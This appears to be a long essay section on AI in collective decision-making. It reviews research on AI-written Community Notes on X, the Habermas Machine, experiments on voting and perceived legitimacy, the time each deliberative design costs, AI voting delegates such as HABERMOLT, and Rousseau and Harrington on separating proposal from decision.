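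Suppose that "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, μ is 0.5, and all raters are equally generous. Raters on the left have a viewpoint of −1 and raters on the right have +1. One note wins over all 80 raters on the left and none of the 20 on the right. It has 80 per cent approval, but a viewpoint of −0.5 explains every rating, so its helpfulness score is 0. Another note wins over 60 per cent of each side. Viewpoint explains none of its support, so its score is 0.1, and it ranks higher with less approval. (The real software also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings.)

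This rule is good at stopping notes that only one side likes, but it can't stop an error that both sides miss. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the rule also gives careful and careless raters equal influence, after allowing for viewpoint.

The best evidence on quality comes from *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). Li and Bakker ran an AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 points higher out of 100. The gap was similar among raters on the left but almost zero among those on the right.

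Raters who found fault with an AI note were less likely to call it biased or speculative than those who found fault with a human one. They were about equally likely to call it incorrect (24 and 23 per cent), and more likely to say that it wasn't needed, often because the AI writer had fact-checked a joke. The AI notes also cited sources with better reputations for accuracy, so raters weren't responding only to tone. But Li and Bakker measured ratings and sources, not whether the notes were true. In 2024, before X admitted AI writers, Allen and colleagues checked notes about COVID-19 and vaccines and found 97 per cent entirely accurate. Approval can therefore be a good guide to accuracy when people write the notes, but this doesn't show that it will be when the writers are models trained to win approval.

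*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street Institute, found that X displayed 18.0 per cent of AI notes and 8.9 per cent of human notes over the seven months to March 2026. AI writers work from posts that users have already flagged, which may explain part of this gap. In Li and Bakker's comparison, X displayed 13 per cent of AI notes and 18 per cent of human notes, but the AI notes tended to arrive later and so collected fewer ratings.

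AI writers now produce many of the Community Notes that X displays. Columbia Journalism Review reported an early count in which eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10 per cent of the notes visible each day. The publication Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent in the first three weeks of May 2026. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's own program accounted for 52 per cent of displayed notes that June.

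Human raters can't keep up with the number of notes being submitted. In R Street Institute's data, 71.5 per cent of AI notes and 79.5 per cent of human notes still needed more ratings, either because few people had rated them or because their support came from one side. X therefore limits how many notes an AI writer can submit, based on how well its earlier notes did. A writer with a net success rate of 10 per cent can submit 50 notes a day, and one with a rate of 20 per cent can submit 500.

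X's own program also predicts how raters will judge a note before they see it. From the largest group of candidate posts in June, it drafted notes for 76,787 posts and submitted notes for 8,981. After submission, it deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings, before most raters have had a chance to see them. This filtering saves volunteers a lot of time, and the program's notes used only 22 per cent of all ratings. But raters mostly see notes that a model predicts they will like, much as the Habermas Machine's participants see only the winners of simulated elections.

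Community Notes raters have an easier task than people approving a summary of a thousand opinions. They can see the post, the note and the sources, and someone who knows the subject may recognise an error. They can also write a rival note. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that since February 2026 they have also been able to suggest changes to some drafts by the model Grok.

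Raters can't approve a note that nobody has proposed, so whoever runs the AI writers has a lot of influence over which posts receive notes. Indicator reports that the AI writers' topics and languages reflect how their operators set them up. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, replied that the growing number of AI notes shows that people value them. Human writers still fill some of the gaps. In June, 30 per cent of posts with a displayed note had no AI note. Li and colleagues had warned that people might lose interest in writing notes once AI wrote so many. Human output stayed roughly stable in R Street Institute's data, but those data end before AI writers reached half of the visible notes.

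## Does a vote on someone else's proposal make people accept the result?

Someone who can't check whether a draft represents her group may still accept it because she had a vote on it. Experiments with human-written proposals partly support this idea. People who vote on a decision usually think it is fairer than non-voters do, but their willingness to accept it depends much more on whether they like it than on whether they voted.

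### Votes on village projects in Indonesia

*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken 2010) reports an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages that were applying to a government programme for small public works such as roads and wells. Each village proposed two projects, one from the village as a whole and one from its women. Olken randomly assigned 32 villages to choose their projects at the programme's usual meetings and 17 to choose them by plebiscite, a direct vote open to all adults (or to all women, for the women's project).

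In both groups, each hamlet held small meetings over several months to collect ideas, then nominated one general project and one women's project. In the meeting villages, the people who attended the village meeting merged overlapping ideas, discussed them with an outside facilitator and chose one. In the plebiscite villages, the programme's facilitators worked with a few elected villagers to merge the ideas before the vote, then printed ballots with a picture and description of each project, and the project with the most votes won.

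In two of the three provinces, the hamlets finished their lists before learning which method their village would use. In the third, they learned the method before making their lists, and the plebiscite villages listed more roads, the most popular kind of project, and fewer water projects. The main results were similar either way.

The plebiscites hardly changed what the villages as a whole chose. Roads and bridges made up 59 per cent of the general projects in plebiscite villages and 61 per cent in meeting villages. The women's projects changed more, and went more often to poorer hamlets. But villagers were much happier with the result. In Olken's survey of about five households per village, the share who thought the project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher in plebiscite villages, the share satisfied with the programme overall was 13 points higher, and the share who said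 they would contribute labour, money or food to the project was 17 points higher. Most of this was labour, which 70 per cent offered in meeting villages and 84 per cent in plebiscite villages. The study ended before construction began, so it could not measure how many people actually contributed.

The plebiscites also drew far more people, on average 807, or 79 per cent of eligible voters. An average meeting drew 48, most of them officials, neighbourhood heads and group representatives. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of voting from the effect of being included at all. Olken does show that satisfaction was linked to participation. Only women could vote on the women's project, and women were more satisfied with it in plebiscite villages, while men were not.

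Holding a plebiscite made villagers 34 percentage points more likely to say that somebody had tried to win their support. One village head persuaded a hamlet to vote for another hamlet's project by promising to lobby for a road there later. Olken found almost no direct gifts to voters in his survey, but he couldn't rule out promises of this kind. Villagers in plebiscite villages were also about 19 points more likely to know which general project had won, though no more likely to have discussed village development with anyone.

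This is encouraging evidence for ratification, but the villagers were choosing among proposals from their own hamlets, so many had a chance to shape the list before voting. The effect also seems to depend on wealth. Plebiscites raised perceived fairness by about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 in a village near the bottom of the sample's range of household spending, but did not raise it in one near the top.

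### Voting and discussion in Swedish classrooms

Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam (2012), in *The effects of direct voting and deliberation on legitimacy beliefs*, tested voting and discussion separately. They gave 12 school classes in Gothenburg (215 pupils) about €11 per pupil. Each class could donate its money to charity or spend it on a class activity. In six classes the pupils decided by secret ballot, and in the other six the teacher decided. Half of the classes in each group first discussed the choice for about 20 minutes. Afterwards, the pupils rated how fairly the decision was made, from 1 to 7.

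| Average fairness rating | With discussion | Without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils voted | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Teacher decided | 4.8 | 3.6 |

Discussion raised the ratings by more than a point when the teacher decided, or by about 0.8 after the researchers adjusted for differences between the pupils, but it added nothing when the pupils voted. This suggests that a design without discussion, like most in this field, can still seem fair to the people who use it. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from discussion before a vote, because ratings near 6 leave little room for improvement, each average comes from only three classes, and a short classroom discussion is a weak version of what theorists mean by deliberation.

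The pupils rated the vote highly even though the researchers had set both options. But the two options covered the obvious choices, and neither contained any wording to argue about, so the vote was unlike one on a slanted draft.

Voting seems to have worked partly by making pupils feel that they had influenced the decision, though they didn't think the decision was better. Pupils who only discussed the choice also felt more influential, even though the teacher could ignore them. A critique round could have the same effect.

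In earlier experiments, including one published by Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson in 2012, everyone had ample opportunity for discussion and only the decision method varied. According to Persson and colleagues, participants rated decisions as more legitimate when they voted directly than when representatives or experts decided. Those experiments couldn't show whether the higher ratings came from voting itself or from combining it with discussion. The classroom results suggest that they came from voting itself.

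### Liking the outcome

Someone can think a decision fair and still refuse to go along with it, so Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) asked people both how fair the process had been and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision. Their paper, *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, reports 28 experiments in Sweden. In most of them, people read about an imaginary decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools, and the researchers varied how the authorities had reached it. In the rest, school classes decided what to do with real money.

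The table gives five of the comparisons. All effects are on a scale from 0 to 1, so an effect of 0.10 equals 0.6 points on the seven-point scale participants used. Effects marked "ns" were not statistically significant. The second and fourth rows appear to come from the 215 pupils described above.

| Comparison | People | Procedure's effect on perceived fairness | Procedure's effect on acceptance | Preferred outcome's effect on acceptance |
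|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum rather than experts, religious symbols | 312 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Class vote rather than an expert decision | 214 | 0.27 | −0.04 (ns) | 0.26 |
| Class vote rather than elected representatives | 240 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Discussion before a class vote | 96 | −0.04 (ns) | 0.01 (ns) | 0.36 |
| Referendum rather than council, ban on begging | 1,001 | 0.12 | 0.02 (ns) | 0.42 |

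In the second row, a vote raised pupils' fairness ratings by about 1.6 points out of 7 but did not make them more willing to accept the decision. Across the 27 main comparisons, getting the preferred outcome always raised acceptance, while the procedure had a significant overall effect on acceptance in only 7.

The first row shows how a procedure's effect shrinks on the way to acceptance. The referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and each unit of perceived fairness went with 0.378 more acceptance. Multiplying the two gives 0.108, and a small direct effect of −0.011 brings the total to 0.097. A preferred outcome raised acceptance directly by 0.323. It also made the process look fairer, by 0.196, which added another 0.074 and brought its total to 0.397. So people judge a procedure partly by what it gives them. (The researchers didn't assign people's fairness judgments at random, so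 some participants may have accepted the decision first and then called the process fair.)

Arnesen, in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, found similar results in two survey experiments with the general population. People found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way, but having influence over it generally made no difference. Arnesen takes this to support the view that citizens want as little involvement as possible. The result isn't enough to support that view, because someone may care about having a vote and still be unwilling to accept an outcome that goes against them.

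Even the Indonesian villages fit the pattern. The plebiscites raised villagers' ratings of how well the project matched their wishes by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while having the project in their own hamlet was associated with a rise of about 0.10. The 21-percentage-point rise sounds larger because it measures how many people moved from the lower half of the scale to the upper half.

Esaiasson and colleagues conclude that governments can gain little acceptance for a policy by changing how they decide on it. This may slightly understate how much procedures matter, because a government can give everyone a vote even though it can't give them all the outcome they want. In the religious symbols case, the referendum raised average acceptance by as much as switching a quarter of the participants from the outcome they disliked to the one they preferred. In the begging case, the effect was equivalent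 to switching about 6 per cent of participants, and the true effect may have been zero.

A bad procedure can also lower acceptance. In one classroom experiment, the organisers sided with the losing option and made the pupils vote again. Acceptance was 0.135 lower than when the organisers stayed neutral, one of the larger procedural effects in the set. A company that kept redrafting its value specification and calling new votes until a draft passed might provoke a similar reaction.

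Most of these decisions had clear winners and losers, whereas a group statement can give many people part of what they want. If the Swedish results also apply to group statements, much of the endorsement for the Habermas Machine's statements probably came from their content rather than from the chance to rank them. Drafting a good compromise might then increase acceptance more than the vote that follows.

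### Does it matter who proposed the options?

Weil and Hänggli Fricker (2023), in *How innovation in participation could increase legitimacy*, varied who set the agenda. They asked 90 people, mostly students at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, to imagine that their town would spend 100,000 francs on one of five projects, such as more parking or less noise. The versions differed in whether the town's executive or its citizens proposed the projects, whether the executive or a citizen vote decided among them, and whether the winner was the respondent's favourite or least favourite. Each respondent judged three versions, and the researchers combined eight ratings, including fairness, trust and willingness to accept the decision, into one legitimacy score.

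A simple majority vote raised the score by 1.40 standard deviations compared with a decision by the executive. Letting citizens propose the projects raised it by only 0.27, and getting the preferred outcome raised it by 0.36. Citizens' proposals raised the score by 0.37 when the respondent's favourite won, but had no clear effect when her least favourite won.

On these figures, people who vote on a list that someone else has written see the process as almost as legitimate as they would if citizens had written the list. That would support designs based on ratification, but the evidence is weak. The sample was small, the decisions were hypothetical, and the effect of voting was far larger than in the Swedish experiments. Two of the eight ratings asked whether respondents had influence or had been able to bring in their views, which a vote almost guarantees. But Weil and Hänggli Fricker report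 similar results when they analysed each rating separately, so those two ratings can't fully explain the larger effect.

The imaginary executive also offered five quite different projects and had no obvious interest in which one won. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when the agenda setter uses its power, as the caretaker did when he offered one party a month. Respondents might have cared more about who wrote the list if all five projects had been of the same kind.

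### The AI penalty

People may react differently when the drafter is a machine. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025, with quotas to match the adult population by age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read about six tasks in running a deliberation, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or translating. The researchers described three of the tasks, chosen at random, as done by AI and the other three as done by humans. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part and rated the quality they expected, using statements such as "I trust this process".

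Respondents were 0.30 points less interested in taking part when AI did the task, and they expected the quality to be 0.29 points lower. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the AI penalty. The gaps are modest, at about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations, but they came from changing only who performed the task.

The penalty varied widely around the average. It was bigger for people who saw AI as a risk to society and smaller for those who saw benefits in it or thought it could develop human qualities such as a sense of humour. Each extra point of perceived risk increased the penalty for interest in taking part by 0.13. For someone average in other respects, that penalty would be 0.04 if their perception of risk was two points below average and 0.56 if it was two points above. Experience of using AI slightly reduced the penalty for interest but did not affect the one for expected quality. General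 attitudes to technology affected neither.

Respondents were especially wary of using AI to summarise, structure arguments and aggregate opinions, yet they rated AI and human fact-checkers about the same. This analysis was exploratory, but it poses a problem for designers, because drafting a group statement involves tasks similar to those that people least wanted to give to AI.

### Why people who try these systems often like them

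People who have used AI mediators reacted favourably, both in DeepMind's experiments and in the groups that divided money between charities. Those reactions seem to conflict with the results above, but both can be right because they concern different people making different comparisons.

As Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out, much of the favourable evidence comes from experiments that require or pay people to take part, whereas joining a public deliberation is usually voluntary. Someone who dislikes AI mediation may never turn up to rate it. For example, a town might invite 1,000 residents to a consultation. If a human runs it, 200 come and 70 per cent are satisfied. If AI runs it, 160 come and 80 per cent are satisfied. The AI version gets the better rating but satisfies 128 people instead of 140, and the 40 who stayed away because of the AI probably differ from those who came. If they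 are mostly people who worry about AI, their absence would be particularly damaging in a consultation on rules for AI models.

The German respondents were also judging a short description, so they had to guess what AI would do. Many may have compared AI with a capable human facilitator. DeepMind's participants compared a specific text written by the machine with one written by a non-professional mediator. A person could reasonably prefer the machine's text to that mediator's and still want a human to run the meeting.

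Experience might therefore reduce the penalty, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge. They reply that most people who are invited will not yet have tried such a system, so first impressions still determine who comes. This is a fair point about recruitment, but their survey measured interest, not attendance, so it can't show how many people would stay away. Attitudes may also have shifted since early 2025 as more people have become used to AI. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to receive real invitations to either AI-run or human-run sessions and counting how many accept.

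None of the experiments described here had people vote on an AI draft and a human draft of a decision that would bind them. The German respondents did not vote on anything, DeepMind's participants had no power to decide, and the Swedish pupils made a binding choice without a written draft. The Swedish classroom design could be adapted quite easily. Each class would receive a sum of money and a one-page plan for spending it, written by either a teacher or a language model. Half the classes would vote on the plan, knowing what would happen if they rejected it, and the other half would have to follow it. Telling only some classes who had written the plan would help separate reactions to the author from reactions to the text. The most useful answers would come from pupils who disliked the plan, because a vote is supposed to make people like them accept the result.

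## How much human time does each design use, and what does it gain?

Voting on a finished statement takes about a minute, while a citizens' assembly can take six weekends. If the vote produced nearly as much legitimacy as the assembly, organisers would have little reason to ask people for more time. Person-hours, which are participants multiplied by the hours each one spends, allow a rough comparison of the time each design uses.

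### Time per question

At 15 minutes each, a Habermas Machine group of five spends 75 person-minutes, or 1.25 person-hours, on a statement. The virtual citizens' assembly used 600 person-hours (200 people for three hours), or about 67 for each of its nine questions. That is 20 minutes per person on each question, none of it spent on hearing experts. (The extra five minutes probably went mostly on the surveys before and after each session.)

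A full assembly takes far longer. The Austrian climate assembly met over six weekends. Assuming 100 people attended for 12 hours each weekend, they would have spent 7,200 person-hours. But an assembly covers a whole subject, and if it agreed on 100 recommendations, it would have spent 72 person-hours on each, not much more than the virtual assembly spent on a question. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI and Collective Decisions* that in-person deliberation often has room for only 100 to 200 people, and that an assembly can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

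Other designs use much less time. A typical first visit to a Polis consultation lasts about four minutes. The Habermas Machine's statements average 126 words, which take about half a minute to read, so reading one and voting on it might take a minute. An AI delegate, which takes part on a person's behalf, first has to learn that person's views. Fulay and colleagues used a 45-minute interview that covered people's backgrounds and three policy topics, or 15 minutes per topic. A delegate could then act on new questions without taking more of the person's time.

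The last column of the table shows how many people could take part if organisers had 4,000 minutes of human time, the amount the virtual assembly used per question.

| Design | Time per participant | Example | Person-hours | People per 4,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 72 hours for a whole subject | 100 people | 7,200 | Fewer than one |
| Habermas Machine, one group | 15 minutes | 5 people | 1.25 | 267 |
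| Habermas Machine, virtual assembly | 20 minutes | 200 people | 67 | 200 |
| AI delegate, interviewed on the topic | 15 minutes | 1,000 people | 250 | 267 |
| Polis consultation | 4 minutes | 1,000 people | 67 | 1,000 |
| Bare vote on one statement | 1 minute | 1,000 people | 17 | 4,000 |
| AI delegate, working from memory | None | Any number | 0 | No limit |

A delegate saves people time compared with the Habermas Machine only when it acts without interviewing them about each topic.

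Large consultations can also leave very little human time for each idea. The typical Polis visitor casts about seven votes a minute, so the million votes in Bowling Green would have taken about 2,400 hours. Divided among 3,940 ideas, that is 36 minutes per idea, less than half the total time five people spend on one statement from the Habermas Machine.

Using a machine as the mediator hardly changes these totals. Tessler and colleagues report that their system wrote statements within seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes, so the machine saves one person's work and some waiting.

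The gains from this time are harder to determine because studies of these designs measured different outcomes. DeepMind, for instance, measured agreement within groups, while Olken measured villagers' satisfaction with a project. Fulay and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison because they tested two uses of participants' time in one experiment and measured the same outcomes for both.

### An interview and a display of other people's experiences

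The experiment concerned what political scientists call losers' consent, people's willingness to accept an outcome as legitimate when it isn't the one they wanted. The 181 participants, all in the United States, voted on three proposals: setting a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and strongly favouring domestic applicants over foreign ones.

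About a week earlier, some participants had talked to a voice-based AI interviewer for 45 minutes. It asked about their childhood, an important relationship and their work, then about their experiences and opinions on the three topics. Some participants also saw a display after voting on each proposal. It showed interviewees as figures on a chart, placed by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. Viewers had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high predicted support, and could hear excerpts from the recordings. After hearing a healthcare worker describe labour shortages, one viewer reconsidered the view that companies should hire locals first.

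42 people had both the interview and the display, 48 had only the interview, 44 had only the display, and 47 had neither. The researchers then showed every participant a decision that went against their own vote.

The table gives the estimated effects in standard deviations, compared with people who had neither. The last column combines the two separate effects with their interaction, which is how much one changes the effect of the other.

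| Outcome | Display only | Interview only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the process | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Understanding how decisions were made | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Willingness to abide by decisions | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The display clearly raised trust and understanding. It also made people regard other participants as more rational and more worthy of respect, by 0.58 on each measure. But it did not change their positions on the proposals or make them more eager to talk to the others. Its effect on willingness to abide by the decisions was smaller and less certain, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Similarly, better procedures in the Swedish experiments raised perceived fairness more than acceptance.

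The interview made people feel heard, and they said they had learned more about the topics, although the questions were only about their own views. The interview had no clear effect on trust or willingness to abide by the decisions.

The display also had less effect on people who had given an interview. The interaction for trust was −0.53, so the display raised their trust by only 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested and reacted more negatively when they lost. The two groups may also have differed from the start, because the researchers recruited the people without interviews separately, while the interviewees had answered questions for 45 minutes and returned a week later.

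The researchers simulated the voting results, which they had fixed in advance, and chose which profiles each viewer saw to match the result. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw people whose predicted support averaged 41 out of 100, while opponents saw people whose predicted support averaged 63. The display still raised trust in the legitimacy of the votes by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. One participant correctly suspected that the percentages weren't real, but was reassured about the profiles by hearing their own recording among them. The method was reasonable for studying how people react to losing, and the recordings were genuine. But an official could use the same display to make an arranged result look fair, so the trust it produces can't show that a result has authority.

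### Legitimacy gained per hour

People who saw the display listened to an average of 358 seconds of audio, about a tenth of an hour, and their trust rose by 0.71 standard deviations, or about 7 per hour. The interview took three quarters of an hour, and trust rose by 0.19 standard deviations, or about 0.25 per hour. By this measure, the display appears nearly 30 times as efficient.

An organiser who relied on this calculation would make bad decisions, partly because the effect of combining two features isn't the sum of their separate effects. The separate effects of the interview and the display on trust sum to 0.90, but people who had both gained an estimated 0.37. Adding the interview to the display would take another 45 minutes of each person's time and, on these estimates, reduce trust by 0.34. Similarly, discussion in the Gothenburg classrooms improved fairness ratings only when pupils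 had no vote.

A rate per hour may also mislead, because it implies that more listening would produce more trust. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, people who listened longer felt more connected to others and reported more change in their own views, but showed little sign of other benefits. Much of the gain in trust might have come from seeing a breakdown of the vote, which takes a few seconds, but the experiment couldn't separate its effect from that of hearing the voices.

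The calculation also leaves out the time viewers spent reading transcripts, rating how connected they felt to each person and guessing how that person would vote. The total time isn't known, but if it was half an hour, the rate falls from 7 to 1.4.

Before anyone could view the display, 90 people gave 45-minute interviews, which took 67.5 person-hours in all. That is 47 minutes for each of the 86 viewers, and adding it to the six minutes of listening lowers the rate to about 0.8. With 10,000 viewers, the same interviews would add only 24 seconds per viewer. The display's efficiency therefore depends mainly on how many people see it, which the experiment did not vary.

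The sample was also small. The 90 per cent interval for the display's effect on trust runs from 0.41 to 1.01, so even the original calculation could give anything from about 4 to 10 per hour.

Better data would fix some of these problems, but an organiser would still have to decide which kind of legitimacy to count. The display did more for trust, while the interview did more to make people feel heard. Feeling heard also seems to have more than one part. The interview raised agreement with a plain statement about having felt heard by 2 points out of 7, while the display raised it by only 0.1. When people rated whether their input had been valuable, the display raised ratings by 1 point and the interview by 0.6. Answers to the three questions used to measure feeling heard were not very consistent with one another (reliability was 0.55, where 1 is perfect). Averaging all these answers would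 hide the choice an organiser has to make.

A more useful experiment would randomly assign people to 5, 15 or 45 minutes of the same activity, show some a decision they liked and others one they disliked, and survey everyone again a few months later. This could show what an extra ten minutes adds for people who disliked the decision, and whether the effect lasts.

### Does effort matter in itself?

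These calculations treat participants' time only as something to save, which leaves out two possible benefits of taking more of it. Someone who gives up a weekend to discuss a bus route shows that she cares about it, and officials might reasonably take her view more seriously than a click on a website. She may also feel more committed to a plan she worked on.

Some evidence suggests that people value taking part for more than getting their views across. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested three ways for 746 Americans to help set budgets for AI safety topics, such as privacy. In direct discussion, each person talked with four AI agents that played other members of the public. In the delegate design, an agent asked each person three questions and then spoke for them in the discussion. In the single-model design, one model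 interviewed each person and wrote the budget. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the delegate and 6.1 for the single model.

Participants generally thought their delegates had represented them accurately. These judgments of accuracy explained almost none of the preference for direct discussion. People seem to have wanted to take part themselves, even when they thought their delegate had put their case correctly.

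That doesn't mean they valued the effort. Direct discussion may have been more interesting, and some participants found it hard to keep up with the AI agents. Other experiments suggest that effort does little by itself. When DeepMind tested the critique round, everyone wrote critiques, but groups preferred statements that used the critiques to ones that didn't. In Olken's villages, most people spent only the time it takes to vote in the plebiscite, yet it raised satisfaction. If Fulay and colleagues are right about their interviewees, extra effort can even make losing harder to accept.

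The hours people give are also a poor signal of commitment because some people have more free time than others. A retired person may easily give up a Saturday, while someone with two jobs and small children may care just as much and be unable to come. Tessler and colleagues (2026) note that people with more time and better organisation can dominate demanding forms of participation. Officials who gave more weight to effort would partly be rewarding spare time. Written effort is becoming a weaker signal too, since a language model can turn one sentence into a long, careful-looking submission.

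The effort people put into deliberation seems to matter mainly for what it produces. If an organiser made everybody copy out the group statement by hand before voting on it, this might screen out people who didn't care, but it would hardly give the statement a better claim to be followed. Spending the same time hearing an objection might strengthen that claim, because somebody could change her mind or notice a missing condition. Some benefits never appear in the final text, such as an outvoted participant's understanding of why others disagreed with her, so an organiser who judged a shorter process only by its statements wouldn't notice that they had been lost.

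### When software votes for people

*Augmented democracy* is the idea of giving every citizen a personal AI agent that she would control and that could vote on her behalf. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* distinguishes this from electing one AI politician to listen to everyone, an idea that has attracted publicity but few votes. A Japanese candidate called AI Mayor received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022.

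An early experiment replaced people in only one step of a deliberation. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained language models to critique draft statements as particular participants in the Habermas Machine would have. They trained the models on 1,332 earlier discussions and tested them on new people and questions. In a debate about a wealth tax, for example, one participant accepted a compulsory tax but warned that a severe one would drive wealthy people abroad. The larger trained model wrote a critique agreeing with the draft and warning against a tax severe enough to make people leave. The smaller one wrote only that the draft captured the issue well.

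The researchers then gave the machine these artificial critiques instead of the real ones. Even when they replaced the whole group's critiques, the revised statements' scores fell little or not at all. DeepMind's own test of critiques didn't include this comparison, which suggests that a model can supply much of what people would have written. But the scores came from a model that predicts people's agreement, not from the participants themselves. The time saved would also be modest, because participants have five of the 15 minutes to write their opinions, and the critique takes up only part of the other ten.

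Jarrett and colleagues consider a model an equivalent representative if it gets an equally good outcome for the person it stands for. They observed that the Habermas Machine tends to disregard critiques that differ sharply from the rest, and that replacing one person's critique made fairly little difference to the result, whichever model wrote it. A model can therefore meet their standard without raising a participant's objection at all, if the machine would have ignored that objection anyway. The researchers intended their models for simulating and improving procedures, and explicitly don't recommend them as substitutes for human accountability.

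A delegate that votes has to predict how its owner would vote. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, a language model read each interview and predicted the person's position on the three proposals. It predicted the correct side 82 per cent of the time, and its estimates of support were off by an average of 17 points out of 100. The interviewer had asked people almost directly about the proposals, including whether employers should take race or gender into account to combat inequality, so these results are less impressive than they sound. A delegate would probably do worse on topics that the interview hadn't covered, which is where it would save the most time.

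Whether 82 per cent accuracy is enough depends on which votes the delegates get wrong. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 residents support a proposal and their delegates misread 180 of the 1,000. If the error rate is the same among supporters and opponents, 564 delegates vote in favour and the proposal still passes. If all 180 misread residents are supporters, only 420 delegates vote in favour and it fails. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) therefore compares emulated votes with real ones both for each person and in the totals for each demographic group. It also describes asking a model for the same person's vote several times and taking the most common answer. This makes the prediction more consistent, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

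A delegate's vote might still be better than no vote at all. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) examines whether AI representatives could make up for people who abstain. According to the paper, results can be much more vulnerable to inaccurate estimates under ordinary majority voting than under the fairer voting methods it recommends. Some people also abstain on purpose, and a delegate that voted on their behalf would override that choice.

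Most people who have tried a delegate find it acceptable, though not as good as taking part. Anthis and colleagues report that their delegates recovered 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure matches the answers to a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. The delegates recovered about 58 per cent of the gap when participants compared all three processes at the end, and about 40 per cent in ratings given during the process. One participant wrote of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". In the direct discussion, participants talked with AI agents. When the researchers asked people to compare a delegate with a discussion among humans, opinions split evenly.

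Delegates can also give some people more influence than others. In 6,000 simulated discussions with five agents each, the final budget overlapped with a persona's preferred budget by an average of 75 per cent when the persona had an agent in the group and 69 per cent when it did not. Telling the agent to state exact figures increased the overlap by about another 2.5 percentage points. Longer messages and a less cooperative manner also increased it. If real delegates behave similarly, people who learn how to instruct them will gain at the expense of those who just answer the questions.

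HABERMOLT, the website on which agents deliberate while their users are away, removes more human work than the other designs. By May 2026, its 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions, about 15 each. At 15 minutes per opinion, as with the Habermas Machine, these would have taken people about 600 hours. Few of the users would have put in that time, so the site mostly creates participation that would not otherwise have happened.

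Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those based on an interview about the topic averaged 0.649. The difference suggests that agents working from memory lose some of what distinguishes their users, though only 33 opinions came from such interviews and the study did not directly test how well opinions matched what users would have written. Longer profiles did not help. When users did correct their agents, they often softened claims that were too absolute, such as by changing "always" to "generally". The agents may have made such claims partly because of the site's instructions to avoid hedging.

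A HABERMOLT user gives most of her consent in advance. She decides how often her agent looks for new deliberations, and the agent decides which to join. A weekly email shows her one recent action that a model has flagged as likely to misrepresent her, which stands unless she changes or withdraws it. When another agent adds a statement after hers has voted, the site places the new statement in the middle of her agent's ranking until the agent next reviews it. Her ballot can therefore contain a preference that neither she nor her agent has expressed.

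A HABERMOLT user may learn of a question only after her agent has answered it. By contrast, a shareholder who gives a proxy general permission to vote for her can usually find out beforehand which questions the meeting will decide. If the HABERMOLT user then corrects her agent's memory, the change affects what it writes in future, but its earlier contributions to similar deliberations stay as they were unless she finds and edits each one. This takes longer the more deliberations the agent joins, so a user who wants to check everything done in her name spends some of the time that the agent saved her.

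## What must be true of an approval for it to bind?

The user of an AI delegate gives most of her consent before any text exists, while people who vote on a finished draft at least approve particular words. An old argument in political theory holds that a law can bind people if they had the final vote on it, whoever wrote it.

### Proposing and deciding

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau has a lawgiver draft a people's laws but gives him "no right of legislation". The draft becomes law only when the people freely vote for it, because nothing else can assure them that one person's view of the common good agrees with theirs. Rousseau notes that most Greek towns had foreigners write their laws. A defender of machine drafting could cite his description of the ideal drafter, a "superior intelligence" that understands human passions without feeling them and cares about people's happiness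 although its own does not depend on them.

Rousseau also thinks that whoever has command over the laws should have no command over people, because otherwise the laws will serve that person's private aims. His example is Lycurgus, who gave up the throne of Sparta before he gave the city its laws. An AI company that drafts a value specification, trains a model on it and sells the model has not given up any comparable power.

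A century earlier, Harrington's *Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656) had separated proposing from deciding for a more practical reason. In his example, two girls share a cake by having one cut it and the other choose a piece. The cutter gets what is left, so she cuts evenly. Harrington wanted a state to work the same way. A small senate would debate and propose, because a few people are usually wiser than the rest, and a larger assembly would decide, because the interest of the few is not everyone's interest.

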